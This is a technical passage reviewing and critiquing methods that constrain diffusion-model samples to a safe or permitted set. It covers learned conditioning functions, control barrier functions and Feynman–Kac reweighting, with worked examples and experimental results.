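Guo, Tang and Xu replace the shortcut with a network that learns how runs actually end. They run the frozen model many times, record the noisy states along the way and label each run 1 if its final sample lies in the permitted set $S$ and 0 if not. The network $\ell$ then has to predict the label from each state:

$$\min_\ell\; E\int \left(\ell_t(x_t) - \mathbf{1}[x_0 \in S]\right)^2 dt$$

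If 60% of the runs through some state end in $S$, the prediction with the least squared error there is 0.6, so the best possible $\ell$ is $h$. This squared-error loss is called the martingale loss. A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, and $h$ is a martingale along the model's runs. If the chance of a safe ending is now 60%, it may be 70% or 50% after the next step, but it averages 60%, because the current chance already accounts for any predictable change.

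All the training runs come from the unguided model. Methods that learn the push by simulating guided runs must generate new data as the push changes, which can make training unstable when permitted outputs are rare.

Sampling needs $\nabla h / h$, however, and a network can approximate $h$ well while getting its slope badly wrong. Adding a ripple of height 0.01 and wavelength 0.01 to the exact $h$ of the two-point example changes $h$ by at most one percentage point, but it changes the slope by as much as 6.3, thirteen times the true slope at $x = -0.5$. Dividing by a small $h$ enlarges such errors further.

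The remedy is a second network $q$ that learns the gradient separately. Consider one short step of an unguided run, and multiply the change in $h$ by the change in the state:

$$\frac{\left(h_{t-\delta}(x_{t-\delta}) - h_t(x_t)\right)\left(x_{t-\delta} - x_t\right)}{g^2\,\delta}$$

Over a short step of length $\delta$, the change in $h$ is roughly its gradient times the random movement, which has variance $g^2\delta$ in every coordinate. Multiplying this change by the movement and dividing by $g^2\delta$ therefore gives roughly $\nabla h$ on average. The covariation loss fits $q$ to this scaled product, and the sampler then uses $q/h$.

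The products are computed with the learned $h$ because the exact one is unknown. For a step of finite size, their average is the slope of the learned function averaged over the places where the step could land, so ripples shorter than the step cancel. For infinitely small steps, their average is the slope at a single point, which still includes the ripples. The improvement must therefore come from the finite steps and from any smoothing the second network adds. Guo, Tang and Xu acknowledge that they have no explicit bound on this part of the error.

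The products are also noisy in high dimensions. With $d$ coordinates, the noise in a single product is about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the gradient. For a Stable Diffusion latent with 16,384 elements, the factor is 128, so the second network would have to average over many steps. The paper's largest experiment has 256 coordinates.

### What the error bounds assume

Suppose the learned gradient of $\log h$ is never off by more than $\eta$, at any state or time. Then the guided output differs in total variation from the model's own distribution restricted to $S$ by at most

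$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\,g_{\max}\sqrt{T}$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the largest noise coefficient and $T$ the length of the run. Errors in the base model come on top, multiplied by $3/(2\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the permitted share of the data. If $g^2$ rises to 20 over a run of length 1, keeping the guidance term below 0.1 requires $\eta \le 0.045$. Spread over 16,384 elements, this allows a typical error of about 0.00035 in each.

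No network with bounded output can meet the assumption right up to the end of a run, because the exact gradient becomes infinite at the edge of the permitted set. The proof requires only a small average squared error along correctly conditioned runs. But training reduces the error along unconditioned runs, and conditioned runs can visit a state up to $1/P(\text{safe})$ times as often. If only 3.8% of a prompt's images are safe, the average squared error during guidance can be 26 times the average along unconditioned runs. Guo, Tang and Xu conjecture that a sufficiently flexible network learns the gradient accurately everywhere, which would remove the difference.

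Their other bound, the one without the factor $1/\rho$, uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This bound still depends on rarity through its assumptions, although they conclude that it suits rare events better. One assumption caps the average of $h^{-3/2}$ over conditioned runs, and the constant in the bound grows with that cap. Conditioned runs visit each state $h/\rho$ times as often as ordinary runs, so the average of $1/h$ over them is exactly $1/\rho$, and the average of $h^{-3/2}$ is at least $\rho^{-3/2}$. The cap must therefore be at least 1.2 when 90% of the data are permitted and at least 135 when 3.8% are.

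The bound requires both the densities and $h$ to be strongly log-concave, which means $h$ would have to fall off from a single peak at least as fast as a bell curve in every direction. A conditioning function for safety would be close to 1 across large regions of harmless images, so it could not have this shape. The assumption also fails in the paper's first experiment, where the permitted set is a half-line.

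### Trials on stocks and hospital queues

That experiment conditions a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 on values above 3, using exact scores. With the martingale loss alone, the cumulative distribution of the samples differed from the correct one by at most 0.069. Learning the gradient separately reduced this to 0.044. Guo, Tang and Xu describe both as close matches, although their statistical test rejects equality for each, with $p$-values below $10^{-49}$. In a two-dimensional experiment that required both coordinates to exceed 1, learning the gradient separately reduced the Wasserstein distance from 0.345 to 0.077.

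A more realistic test simulates 64 days of returns for four American stocks, conditioned on Tesla losing more than 5% over the last ten days. Running the unguided model and keeping only the samples that meet the condition gives the correct answer. For a portfolio with equal weights, those samples have an average return of $-2.21\%$ over the last five days. At guidance scale 1, where the theory applies, the martingale loss gives $-0.01\%$ and the covariation loss $-0.36\%$, so the learned push is evidently much too weak. The paper raises the scale to 5 for the martingale loss and 2 for the covariation loss, which gives $-1.34\%$ and $-1.13\%$. At scale 5, the covariation loss overshoots to $-3.41\%$.

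Guo, Tang and Xu also generate waiting times for a hospital simulation. When they conditioned exponentially distributed times on exceeding 1, about 9% of the samples were still below 1. They regard this as an advantage because it makes the stress test less rigid. At the same rate, about one image in eleven from a safety filter would be unsafe, though none of their experiments involves images.

### Learning $h$ from yes-or-no labels

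Another way to obtain training pairs is to add noise directly to labelled clean data. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (Jaiswal and Farooque, 2026) trains a small network to predict from the noised image whether the clean one met the constraint. The label can come from any program that returns yes or no, even one that provides no gradient.

Labels on clean images are enough for a network to learn a probability at every noise level. In the two-point example, many noised points land near $x = -0.5$. About 60% of them started at $+1$ and have label 1, and the rest started at $-1$ and have label 0. The network cannot tell them apart, so its best prediction under squared error is 0.6, which is the value of $h$ there. The noisy-image classifiers of Dhariwal and Nichol learn the same function, because the same function minimizes their loss. Jaiswal and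 Farooque therefore do not present their estimator as new, and their main finding concerns how to use it.

Noised data and the model's own runs define slightly different conditioning functions. The data's $h$ is the chance that a noised photograph was safe before the noise was added. The model's $h$ is the chance that the sampler will produce a safe image from its current state. The two agree if the model reverses the noise perfectly. Otherwise, they differ by the component of the score error along the gradient of $h$, added up along the model's runs. Only the model's $h$ conditions what the sampler produces, but learning it takes more computation. One method in the paper's comparison used five million network evaluations to produce 5,000 labelled final samples, whereas noising labelled images needs none.

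The gap between noised photographs and the diffusion model's own runs can be small. Jaiswal and Farooque trained a network on noised CIFAR-10 images to recognise whether more than 5% of the pixels are clearly red, then compared its forecasts with the outcomes of 2,000 unguided runs. With 1,000 steps per run, the average calibration error was 0.051 on both noised photographs and the model's runs. With 100 steps, the model produced such images 46.0% of the time instead of 31.5%, and the error on its runs rose to 0.155. Practical samplers often take 50 steps or fewer, so the difference may matter for them.

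For text-to-image models, omitting the prompt leaves a larger gap. The network that Jaiswal and Farooque trained for Stable Diffusion receives the latent and the noise level but not the prompt. A version for nudity would therefore share Safe Denoiser's problem of starting from the same probability for harmless and adversarial prompts.

### Why the size of the step matters

Since $\nabla \log h = \nabla h / h$, the exact push tends to be larger for samples that are less likely to succeed. Some guidance methods discard this information by rescaling every gradient to a fixed length. To measure the effect of discarding it, Jaiswal and Farooque kept the direction of each push but set its size to the average at that noise level. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that met six constraints at guidance scale 2. For the last column, they kept the same average step size but weighted each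 sample's step by $1/h$.

| Constraint | No guidance | Step from $\nabla \log h$ | Equal steps | Steps weighted by $1/h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red pixels | 31.3 | 99.0 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| Top half brighter | 23.1 | 99.7 | 82.5 | 94.3 |
| Many edges | 16.5 | 93.9 | 71.7 | 84.9 |
| Pale colours | 16.8 | 92.0 | 73.5 | 83.8 |
| Shows a cat | 16.6 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 42.0 |
| Shows a ship | 7.3 | 54.9 | 51.0 | 51.3 |

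For the first two constraints, they repeated the test with three independently trained classifiers, and equal steps lowered the success rate by 17.0 to 18.5 points each time. FID against real images that meet the constraint changed by at most 1.2, so the higher success rate did not make the images worse. This is direct evidence that guidance strength should follow the probability of failure, whereas negative prompting uses a constant weight.

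The effect is much smaller for cats and ships, at 1.2 and 3.9 points. These two constraints resemble a safety rule more closely than the others, because they concern what the picture shows rather than simple pixel statistics. They are also much harder to enforce. Even at scale 15, guidance produced a recognisable cat only 71.5% of the time.

Rescaled gradients can satisfy the pixel constraints 100% of the time with a larger scale, but the images then lose variety. At scale 5, rescaled guidance toward red pixels had an FID of 187, compared with 58 for the learned $h$, and many of its images showed a small object on a red background.

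Separately trained networks can also be combined by adding their gradients, which would allow one network for each kind of harm. The sum is exact if the constraints are independent given the noisy state. Jaiswal and Farooque tested two conflicting constraints, red pixels and pale colours, and the share of images that met both rose from 0.5% to 83.4% at scale 10. The sum can therefore be useful even when the constraints are not independent, although it then no longer has a known target distribution.

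### From 7.2% to 60.0% on Stable Diffusion

The only experiment on a large image model uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 and guides it towards greyscale images, defined as those with an average colour saturation below 0.10. The network learned from 30,000 COCO photographs, of which 6.1% met this definition. Guidance raised the share of greyscale images from 7.2% to 33.1% at scale 10, 51.1% at scale 35 and 60.0% at scale 75. The CLIP score fell only slightly, from 26.2 to 26.0, and the time per image rose from 0.81 to 1.03 seconds.

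An exact correction would have satisfied the constraint in every image at a scale of 1. At a scale of 75, 60.0% of the images satisfied it, and neither the h-transform nor any bound in the paper applies at that scale. If the constraint had been the absence of nudity, the same rate would have left 40% of the images unsafe. The rate is an average over one set of captions, so it does not guarantee the same result for other prompts.

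Jaiswal and Farooque attribute the large scales to the ordinary prompt guidance, which makes the noise prediction larger relative to the correction. The gradient may also be part of the cause. The network classified between 94.7% and 98.4% of held-out photographs correctly, depending on the noise level, but always answering "not greyscale" would score about 94%. Rescaling the gradient worked slightly better here, with 65.1% at scale 10, before the figure fell to 24.7% at scale 75. Jaiswal and Farooque do not claim that their finding about step size carries over to Stable Diffusion.

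Even on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 steps, the learned network at scale 1 did not always satisfy the constraints. It satisfied the red-pixel constraint in 80.3% of images and the brightness constraint in 90.9%.

### Estimating $h$ without training

The method that Zhu and colleagues presented in February 2026, which estimates $h$ by simulating continuations of the current run, needs neither a trained network nor labelled data. The gradient comes from an identity:

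$$\nabla h_t(x) = E\left[\mathbf{1}[x_0 \text{ is safe}]\;\nabla_x \log \phi(x_{t-\delta} \mid x_t = x)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the Gaussian density of the next step. Only this density has to be differentiated, so the detector can be any program. The identity assumes that the learned score changes smoothly with the state and that the event has positive probability under the model. The continuations come from the sampler, with its actual steps and prompt, so the estimate targets the model's $h$ and is unaffected by differences between the data and the model.

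Simulating the continuations takes a lot of computation. With 50 steps and 20 continuations at each, the basic algorithm needs 25,500 extra network evaluations, enough to generate 510 complete images. Redrawing until an image is safe takes about 26 complete images, even when only 3.8% of a prompt's images are safe. The continuations that succeed at the first step are also already safe images, drawn from almost the right distribution. Zhu and colleagues call the basic algorithm a prototype and report that their final algorithm samples about as efficiently as the base model. They tested the final algorithm on control tasks, not on images.

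The estimate is least reliable for dangerous prompts. If the chance of a safe ending is 3.8%, there is a 46% chance that all 20 continuations end unsafely. The estimated gradient is then zero, so the sampler gets no guidance in a state that requires strong guidance.

### Errors that remain when the form is exact

All three estimates of $h$ enter the sampler through the correct formula, so at scale 1 their mistakes come from the estimate, the base model and the finite steps. Girsanov's theorem measures the first of these. For a learned push $v$, the divergence between correctly conditioned and guided runs, apart from the difference at the start, is

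$$\frac{1}{2}\,E\int g(t)^2\,\left|\,v_t(x_t) - \nabla \log h_t(x_t)\right|^2 dt$$

with the average taken over correctly conditioned runs. Jaiswal and Farooque measured how well their gradient pointed in the right direction for one constraint, that a handwritten digit be a 3. They estimated the correct direction from 1,000 continuations per state. In the noisier part of the run, the cosine between the learned and estimated directions was between 0.47 and 0.54, an angle of roughly 60 degrees. Noise in the reference may account for part of that angle.

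If the cosine were 0.5 everywhere, even the best step length would leave three quarters of the original divergence. Guidance at scale 5 still produced a 3 in 95.1% of the images. Guidance can therefore have a high success rate even when its push is far from the exact one, and that rate does not show that the successful images have the right proportions.

A network trained on a detector's labels also learns the detector's mistakes, and with a finite number of sampling steps, some runs can still produce unsafe outputs.

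Checking the finished image would catch the runs where guidance fails, provided the detector is correct. If guidance succeeds 97% of the time, redrawing the failures brings the average to only 1.03 runs per image. Redrawing cannot correct the relative frequencies of the images that pass, which still depend on the guidance.

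## Barrier functions: hard guarantees from control theory

A learned conditioning function makes unsafe images rarer but does not rule them out. Engineers who build controllers for cars and walking robots often require instead that the system never leave a given set of states. They usually enforce this with a control barrier function, which several groups have built into diffusion sampling since 2023.

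### The barrier condition and the smallest correction

A barrier function $b$ is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. In the 1940s Nagumo proved that a moving point stays inside such a set exactly when $b$ never falls while the point is on the edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey the modern version, which also limits how fast the point may approach the edge from inside:

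$$\dot b \ge -\kappa\,b$$

Here $\dot b$ is the rate of change of $b$ along the motion and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. For a car, let $b$ be the distance to a wall in metres and $\kappa = 0.5$ per second. The car may approach the wall at no more than 5 metres per second when it is ten metres away, at no more than 1 metre per second when it is two metres away, and not at all once it touches the wall. If the point starts outside the set, where $b$ is negative, the same condition forces $b$ to rise toward zero.

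Suppose an existing controller wants to move with velocity $v$. A safety filter adds the smallest correction $u$ that satisfies the condition:

$$\min_u\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b \cdot (v + u) \ge -\kappa\,b$$

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. With a single constraint, its solution is a formula:

$$u = \frac{\max\left(0,\; -\kappa b - \nabla b \cdot v\right)}{\|\nabla b\|^2}\,\nabla b$$

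For example, suppose numbers up to 0.8 are safe, so $b = 0.8 - x$, and let $\kappa = 2$. At $x = 0.7$, the number may rise at a rate of at most 0.2. If the controller proposes a rate of 0.5, the filter subtracts 0.3. If it proposes 0.1, the filter changes nothing. This calculation uses only the current state and velocity, whereas the h-transform requires the probability of a safe ending.

### SafeDiffuser

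Some robots plan with a diffusion model that turns noise into a path, which is a list of positions. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2025) gives every position on the path a barrier and solves the quadratic program at each denoising step. Because the path starts as noise, some positions almost certainly begin inside an obstacle. The ordinary condition would move $b$ toward zero, but $b$ might not reach it before the run ends. The first variant therefore moves $b$ toward a positive margin, so that it crosses zero in time.

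This variant can trap a position against an obstacle, far from the previous one, which leaves a jump in the path. Two other variants relax the condition early in the run, one by adding a slack variable whose weight fades to zero and the other by using a limit on $b$ that tightens on a schedule. The table gives results for a maze with complex-shaped obstacles. A negative value in the second column means a path entered an obstacle.

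| Method | Lowest $b$ | Task score | Paths with a trapped position |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $-0.894$ | 1.60 | – |
| Classifier guidance | $-0.979$ | 0.38 | – |
| Barrier with margin | 0.010 | 1.52 | 100% |
| Barrier with fading slack | 0.010 | 1.56 | 46% |
| Barrier with tightening limit | 0.003 | 1.54 | 47% |

All three variants kept every position out of the obstacles with little loss in score, whereas classifier guidance lost most of the score and still left some positions inside obstacles. The general solver raised the time per denoising step from 0.006 to 0.107 seconds, but a closed-form solution took only 0.007. On a simulated robot arm, joint limits raised the reward from 0.65 to 0.93, perhaps because they prevented collisions. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) has since combined barriers with a planner that refines the path at each denoising step, and tested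 the method on a physical arm.

The trapped paths satisfy the constraint at every listed position but contain jumps that a sensible path would not have. The filter moves only the positions that violate the constraint, and only as far as needed to satisfy it, whereas conditioning would replace the whole path with another that the model might have generated.

### A safe set that tightens as the noise falls

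Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, apply the idea to diffusion models in general, including image generators. They add a slack to the barrier:

$$\tilde b(x,t) = b(x) + \varepsilon(t)$$

The slack is large enough at $t = 1$ for the starting noise to count as safe, and it shrinks to zero at $t = 0$. The states with $\tilde b \ge 0$ form a tube that narrows to the safe set. SafeDiffuser's tightening limit has the same form, although Gadginmath and colleagues describe the earlier work as relying on a different mechanism.

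At each step of size $\delta$ the model proposes a move $\Delta$, which includes the random jitter. The filter adds the smallest correction $c$ for which

$$\nabla b \cdot (\Delta + c) \ge \left(\varepsilon'(t) - \kappa\,\tilde b\right)\delta$$

The first term on the right is the speed at which the tube narrows, and the second lets the state approach the tube's edge. By their theorem, if such a correction exists at every moment, the run stays in the tube and the finished sample has $b \ge 0$. This holds even if the safe set is not convex and the model is inaccurate. However, the filter needs the value of the noise before it computes the correction. Over a short step of length $\delta$, the noise moves the state by about $\sqrt{\delta}$, while a bounded correction chosen in advance moves it by only about $\delta$, so it could not reliably keep the state in the tube.

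The correction formula divides by $\|\nabla b\|^2$, so it fails where the gradient is zero. Gadginmath and colleagues assume a nonzero gradient on the edge of the safe set and conclude that the program always has a solution. This assumption does not cover the edge of the tube, where the filter works, because early in the run that edge lies far outside the safe set. For example, $b$ might have a small separate peak of height $-0.3$ in that outer region. When the slack falls below 0.3, a run on that peak is no longer in the tube, and no continuous path leads from the peak to the rest of the tube without leaving the tube.

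The theorem also concerns continuous time, whereas the algorithm takes discrete steps and treats $b$ as linear over each one. The paper gives the error of this approximation as order $\delta^2$, but for a curved barrier it is order $\delta$, because the noise in each step has size $\sqrt{\delta}$. Gadginmath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on the resulting violations, though they report no violations in any finished sample.

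### A window in a bedroom

For images, they used an existing model of bedrooms that works directly on pixels, and required a patch of 50 × 70 pixels to match a picture of a window. Each pixel had its own barrier, equal to 0.005 minus its squared distance from the reference colour, with looser limits near the border of the patch. The quadratic program then splits into one small problem per pixel. The window appeared intact with both 50 and 200 steps, and with 200 the model drew a coherent bedroom around it.

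Redrawing until this window appeared by chance would practically never succeed, and estimating $h$ from ordinary runs would fail for the same reason. A barrier filter needs no successful examples, so it suits precise constraints that the model almost never meets.

The tube also improves on projecting every noisy image straight onto the constraint. When the lower third of the picture had to be dark, projection at every step produced a flat black band, while the filter produced dark furniture. In a robot task that involved pushing a T-shaped block to a target, the filter cut violations of a smoothness limit from 14 per episode to zero. The average reward stayed at 0.92, and the time per sample rose from 47 to 63 milliseconds.

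### Why staying inside a set is not conditioning on it

Suppose the data are uniform on $[0, 1]$ and values above 0.8 are unsafe. Projection moves every unsafe value to the nearest safe one, so 20% of the samples land on exactly 0.8 and the others stay where they were. Conditioning spreads that 20% evenly over the safe interval, which raises the density there from 1 to 1.25.

| | Projection | Conditioning |
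|---|---|---|
| Unsafe samples | 0% | 0% |
| Samples between 0.79 and 0.80 | 21% | 1.25% |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Least average distance from the original samples | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| KL divergence from the original distribution | infinite | 0.223 nats |

Projection and conditioning would both have an attack success rate of zero. Projection moves samples less than conditioning does, but it changes the probabilities more. Its KL divergence from the original distribution is infinite because it gives a probability of 20% to a single point that originally had none.

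A barrier filter can produce the same pile. If $\kappa\delta = 1$, the program requires only that the next state lie in the tube, so the filter projects onto the tube. With this setting, in a deterministic sampler with small steps and a slack that shrinks linearly, every run that would have ended above 0.8 ends at exactly 0.8. This happens because runs in one dimension cannot overtake each other and the filter pushes a run only at the edge of the tube. Jitter would spread the pile out, but the rule does not restore the correct proportions.

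A smaller $\kappa$ causes a different problem, because the filter can then damage runs that would have ended safely without it. Gadginmath and colleagues use $\kappa = 0.5$ in their experiments, which allows $\tilde b$ to fall by at most 39% over a run of length 1. Without a filter, a deterministic run that starts from standard normal noise at $-1$ would end safely near 0.16. With the filter, its barrier value starts at 1.8 and must be at least 1.09 at the end, which puts the sample at $-0.29$ or lower, where there are no data. This hardly matters for the window, because the barrier for a pixel can never exceed 0.005, but it would matter for a safety rule that most images already satisfy by a wide margin.

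Gadginmath and colleagues' second theorem ties the KL divergence between filtered and unfiltered samples to the energy of the push, using the integral from Girsanov's formula. That formula holds when the push is chosen before the noise is known, but this filter sets it afterward. Consider a single step that draws a standard normal number, with values above 0.8 again unsafe. The filter moves the 21% that land above 0.8 back to 0.8, so the true divergence is infinite. The energy formula gives 0.058 nats, which is less than even the 0.238-nat minimum for any perfectly safe method in this case. The theorem therefore provides no valid bound on how far the filter changes the model's distribution.

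In *Safety-Guided Flow*, Kim, Kim and Park (2026) likewise object that barrier-based planners lack a probabilistic view of the data. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026), by contrast, explicitly targets the model's distribution restricted to the permitted set, and draws reference samples from it by rejection. Its sampler predicts a clean sample, projects it onto the set and adds noise again. Later steps can move the sample away from the set's edge, but this alone does not guarantee that samples follow the target distribution.

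### Least at each step and least over the whole run

Even when the push is chosen before the noise, the smallest correction at each step need not add up to the smallest correction overall. Suppose a run has two equal steps left and must shift by one unit in total, and $g^2$ is 4 in the first step and 1 in the second. Up to a constant factor, a shift $c$ takes energy $c^2/g^2$. If the tube is still loose during the first step, the filter makes no correction then and makes the whole shift in the second, which takes energy 1. Shifting 0.8 first and 0.2 afterward takes 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20.

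Early correction can also waste control effort, because some runs that look risky would have become safe without it. The h-transform, the control of least energy, resolves this by weighing how likely each state is to end safely. The filter doesn't estimate this likelihood and accounts for later steps only through a preset schedule for narrowing the tube. Gadginmath and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is greedy and suggest planning several steps ahead.

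They compared four schedules on the window task. They expected early narrowing to work best, since a push does less harm when noise is high. The slack column below follows from their formulas. The linearisation error is the largest difference in one run between the barrier's actual value and its straight-line prediction. FID compares the area outside the patch in 500 filtered and 500 unfiltered images.

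| Schedule for the slack | Slack left at $t = 0.5$ | Largest linearisation error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 7.42 | 47.1 |
| Exponential, mild | 32% | 10.04 | 47.2 |
| Exponential, strong | 18% | 5.81 | 47.2 |
| Cubic, $t^3$ | 13% | 22.69 | 47.2 |

The cubic schedule narrows early, much like the strong exponential one, because $t^3$ falls fastest near $t = 1$. The paper mistakenly calls it back-loaded and attributes its large error to late narrowing. Since the best and worst errors come from similar schedules, the experiment doesn't support early narrowing. FID hardly differs between schedules, so the choice had no visible effect on the rest of the picture.

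Another test shows that late corrections are necessary. When Gadginmath and colleagues switched the filter off for the last 5% of the run, the window looked the same. Switching it off for the last 30% removed the fine lines in the glass, and switching it off for the last 60% removed the landscape behind the glass.

### A barrier for "unsafe"

All these guarantees concern the set where $b \ge 0$, so they depend on how accurately $b$ identifies safe samples. An obstacle or a reference colour has an exact formula, but nudity and violence do not. The 2023 preprint of *SafeDiffuser* suggested that the method could guarantee desired content in generated images, such as a cat, but did not explain how to construct the barrier. Gadginmath and colleagues tried CLIP scores and neural classifiers for the barrier. These failed on several occasions because the classifier rated an unsafe sample as safe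 with high confidence, so the filter did not correct it.

Even when the filter acts, it may leave the unsafe content in place. The quadratic program finds the smallest change that satisfies the barrier. If the barrier is a classifier, that change may produce an adversarial example, an image altered just enough to change the classifier's output while a person still sees the same content. The method also evaluates $b$ on the noisy state itself, where an ordinary nudity detector is unreliable.

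Latent models add another obstacle. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Gadginmath and colleagues used $b(\mathcal{D}(z))$ as the barrier, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the decoder and $z$ the latent. They asked for the same window in a rustic bedroom. Something different appeared in the right place, but it was blurred, discoloured and blended into the wall. They conclude that satisfying the constraint exactly in latent space does not carry over to the decoded image, because the decoder is not invertible and distorts the edge of the safe set.

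This explanation is incomplete, because the condition $b(\mathcal{D}(z)) \ge 0$ applies to the decoded image. If the final latent had met it, the window would have matched within the tolerance, whether or not the decoder is invertible, so the filter must have failed to enforce the condition. One possible reason is that no latent decodes to that exact window. A patch of 50 × 70 pixels contains 10,500 colour values, but only about 220 numbers in the latent cover the same area. The straight-line approximation may also be poor for a decoder with many layers.

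Gadginmath and colleagues propose retraining the decoder or correcting the pixels after decoding. The correction could restore the guarantee for constraints with an explicit formula, but it would project the finished image onto the safe set, so samples would again pile up at the edge.

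## Feynman–Kac correctors: reweighting many runs to remove bias

A barrier filter can keep every sample in the safe set and still produce safe images in the wrong proportions. Statisticians have long corrected this kind of error by running the sampler many times, giving each run a weight that compensates for how over- or under-represented it is, and drawing the final samples according to those weights. Feynman–Kac correctors apply this method to guided diffusion models. They are named after a formula that links weighted random processes to differential equations.

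### Exact scores, wrong distribution

Classifier-free guidance at scale $\lambda$ is meant to sample from the density $p(x)^{1-\lambda}\,p(x \mid c)^{\lambda}$. The combined score is correct for this density only when no noise is left. At earlier times, the sampler should use the score of this density after noise is added to it, but it instead combines the scores of two densities that were noised separately.

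Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, give an example with bell curves centered at zero. The model's distribution has variance 2 without the prompt and 1 with it. At scale 3 the nominal target has variance 0.5, so after adding noise of variance 1 it should have variance 1.5. Guidance instead combines the two noised curves, which have variances 3 and 2, and this gives a variance of $1/(3/2 - 2/3) = 1.2$. At this noise level the guided score pulls toward zero 25% too strongly. The finished samples have variance 0.39 with a random sampler and 0.25 with a deterministic one, instead of 0.5, even though both samplers use exact scores.

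They explain that each guided random step amounts to an ordinary deterministic step for the prompt plus a random correction toward the density for scale $2\lambda - 1$. At scale 3, the correction is toward the density for scale 5. In another of their examples, the prompt selects one of two well-separated clusters. The target density for every scale above 1 is then practically the same as for scale 1, but guidance still shifts the samples away from the cluster's center.

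The error also changes how often different kinds of image appear. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) models a prompt's images as several clusters, and the images without a prompt as a single bell curve with the same spread as each cluster. It derives the exact output of a deterministic guided sampler. Guidance moves the clusters farther from the overall mean and also favours images close to the one that would result from a starting noise of zero.

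They tested this on the FLUX-Klein-9B model with prompts whose images split almost evenly between two kinds at scale 1, such as a subject facing left or right. As the scale rose, the kind that the model produced from nearly zero noise made up a growing share of 512 images. (They removed only the coarse structure of the noise because starting at exactly zero often produced artifacts.) The other kind never disappeared, as their theory predicts.

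### Deriving the weight

Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, calculate the weight that makes up for the mismatch. Adding noise changes the logarithm of any density $q$ at the rate

$$\partial_t \log q = -\nabla \cdot f - f \cdot \nabla \log q + \tfrac{1}{2}g^2\left(\Delta \log q + |\nabla \log q|^2\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the sum of the second derivatives. Let $s_1$ be the score without the prompt and $s_2$ the score with it. The logarithm of the nominal target is $(1-\lambda)$ times one log-density plus $\lambda$ times the other, up to a constant. All the terms on the right combine in the same proportions except the squared gradient, which leaves a remainder:

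$$(1-\lambda)|s_1|^2 + \lambda|s_2|^2 - |(1-\lambda)s_1 + \lambda s_2|^2 = \lambda(1-\lambda)\,|s_1 - s_2|^2$$

Sampling runs in the opposite direction, which reverses the sign. In a guided step of size $\delta$, the logarithm of a run's weight must therefore grow by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,g^2\,\lambda(\lambda - 1)\,|s_2 - s_1|^2\,\delta$$

At scales 0 and 1 the weight stays constant because there is nothing to correct. In the bell-curve example at scale 3, the two scores differ by 1/3 for a run at $x = 2$ when the noise has variance 1. As the noise variance falls by 0.1, that run gains about 3% in weight relative to a run at $x = 0$. Runs far from the center gain the most, which spreads the samples back out toward the correct variance of 0.5. Computing the weights needs no extra network evaluations, because guidance already computes both scores.

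If a sampler applied the weights only at the end, a few runs would usually outweigh all the others. Sequential Monte Carlo, which *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026) describes as a generalization of importance sampling, applies them along the way. It moves a batch of runs, called particles, forward by one step, updates their weights, and draws a new batch from the old one in proportion to the weights, so heavy particles get copied and light ones tend to disappear. It then resets all weights to the same value, and fresh noise separates the copies.

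### Sixty-four runs for one image

Skreta and colleagues tested the correction on SDXL by generating 16 images for each of eight prompts, which each asked for two objects in different colours. In the table, ImageReward predicts human preference, and GenEval uses object and colour detectors to check whether the images match the prompt.

| Sampler | Runs per distinct image | CLIP score | ImageReward | GenEval |
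|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, scale 7.5 | 1 | 36.71 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Corrected, scale 5.5 | 64 | 36.72 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Corrected with damped weights, scale 5.5 | about 64 | 37.85 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

The corrected samplers followed the prompts better, but they used 64 times as many runs, and the comparison didn't include picking the best of 64 ordinary images. All three scores measure how good the images are, not whether they come from the nominal target, so the experiment doesn't show that the correction removed the bias.

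The undamped version also produced nearly identical images within each batch, even large ones, so Skreta and colleagues kept one image from each batch of 64 and then ran a new batch. For the damped version, they divided the logarithms of the weights by a constant, which makes the correction inexact, and resampled only during part of the run. A batch of 1,024 then gave about 16 distinct images.

### When a few runs hold all the weight

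The usual measure of this degeneracy is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$. If one of 16 particles has 100 times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size is about 1.3. Resampling then replaces most of the batch with copies of the heavy particle.

Fresh noise only partly restores diversity among the particles. *Test-Time Scaling of Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models with Noise-Rejuvenated Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) shows cases on Stable Diffusion 3 where all four particles descend from one ancestor. Adding noise makes the final images differ in fine detail instead of being identical, but the particles still share much of their history.

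A better drift reduces the need for weights. *DriftLite* (2025) proves that there is always an additional drift that makes the weights constant. The h-transform provides this drift when the process is conditioned on a safe image.

### What more particles cannot fix

In July 2026, Strasman, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling*, bounded the total error of such methods. Suppose we use a batch of $M$ particles to estimate an average under the conditioned data distribution, such as the share of images with some property. Their bound has the form

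$$\frac{C_1}{\sqrt{M}} + C_2\,\varepsilon_{\text{start}} + C_3\sqrt{\delta} + C_4\,\varepsilon_{\text{score}} + C_5\,\varepsilon_{\text{potential}}$$

Using four times as many particles halves the first term and leaves the others unchanged. Making the steps a quarter as long halves the third term. The remaining terms come from the starting distribution, the learned score and the potentials (the functions that set the weights). In a test on a mixture of bell curves, the error fell as $M$ grew, then levelled off when the scores or the steps were inexact. Errors made early in a run mattered less because later steps partly erased them.

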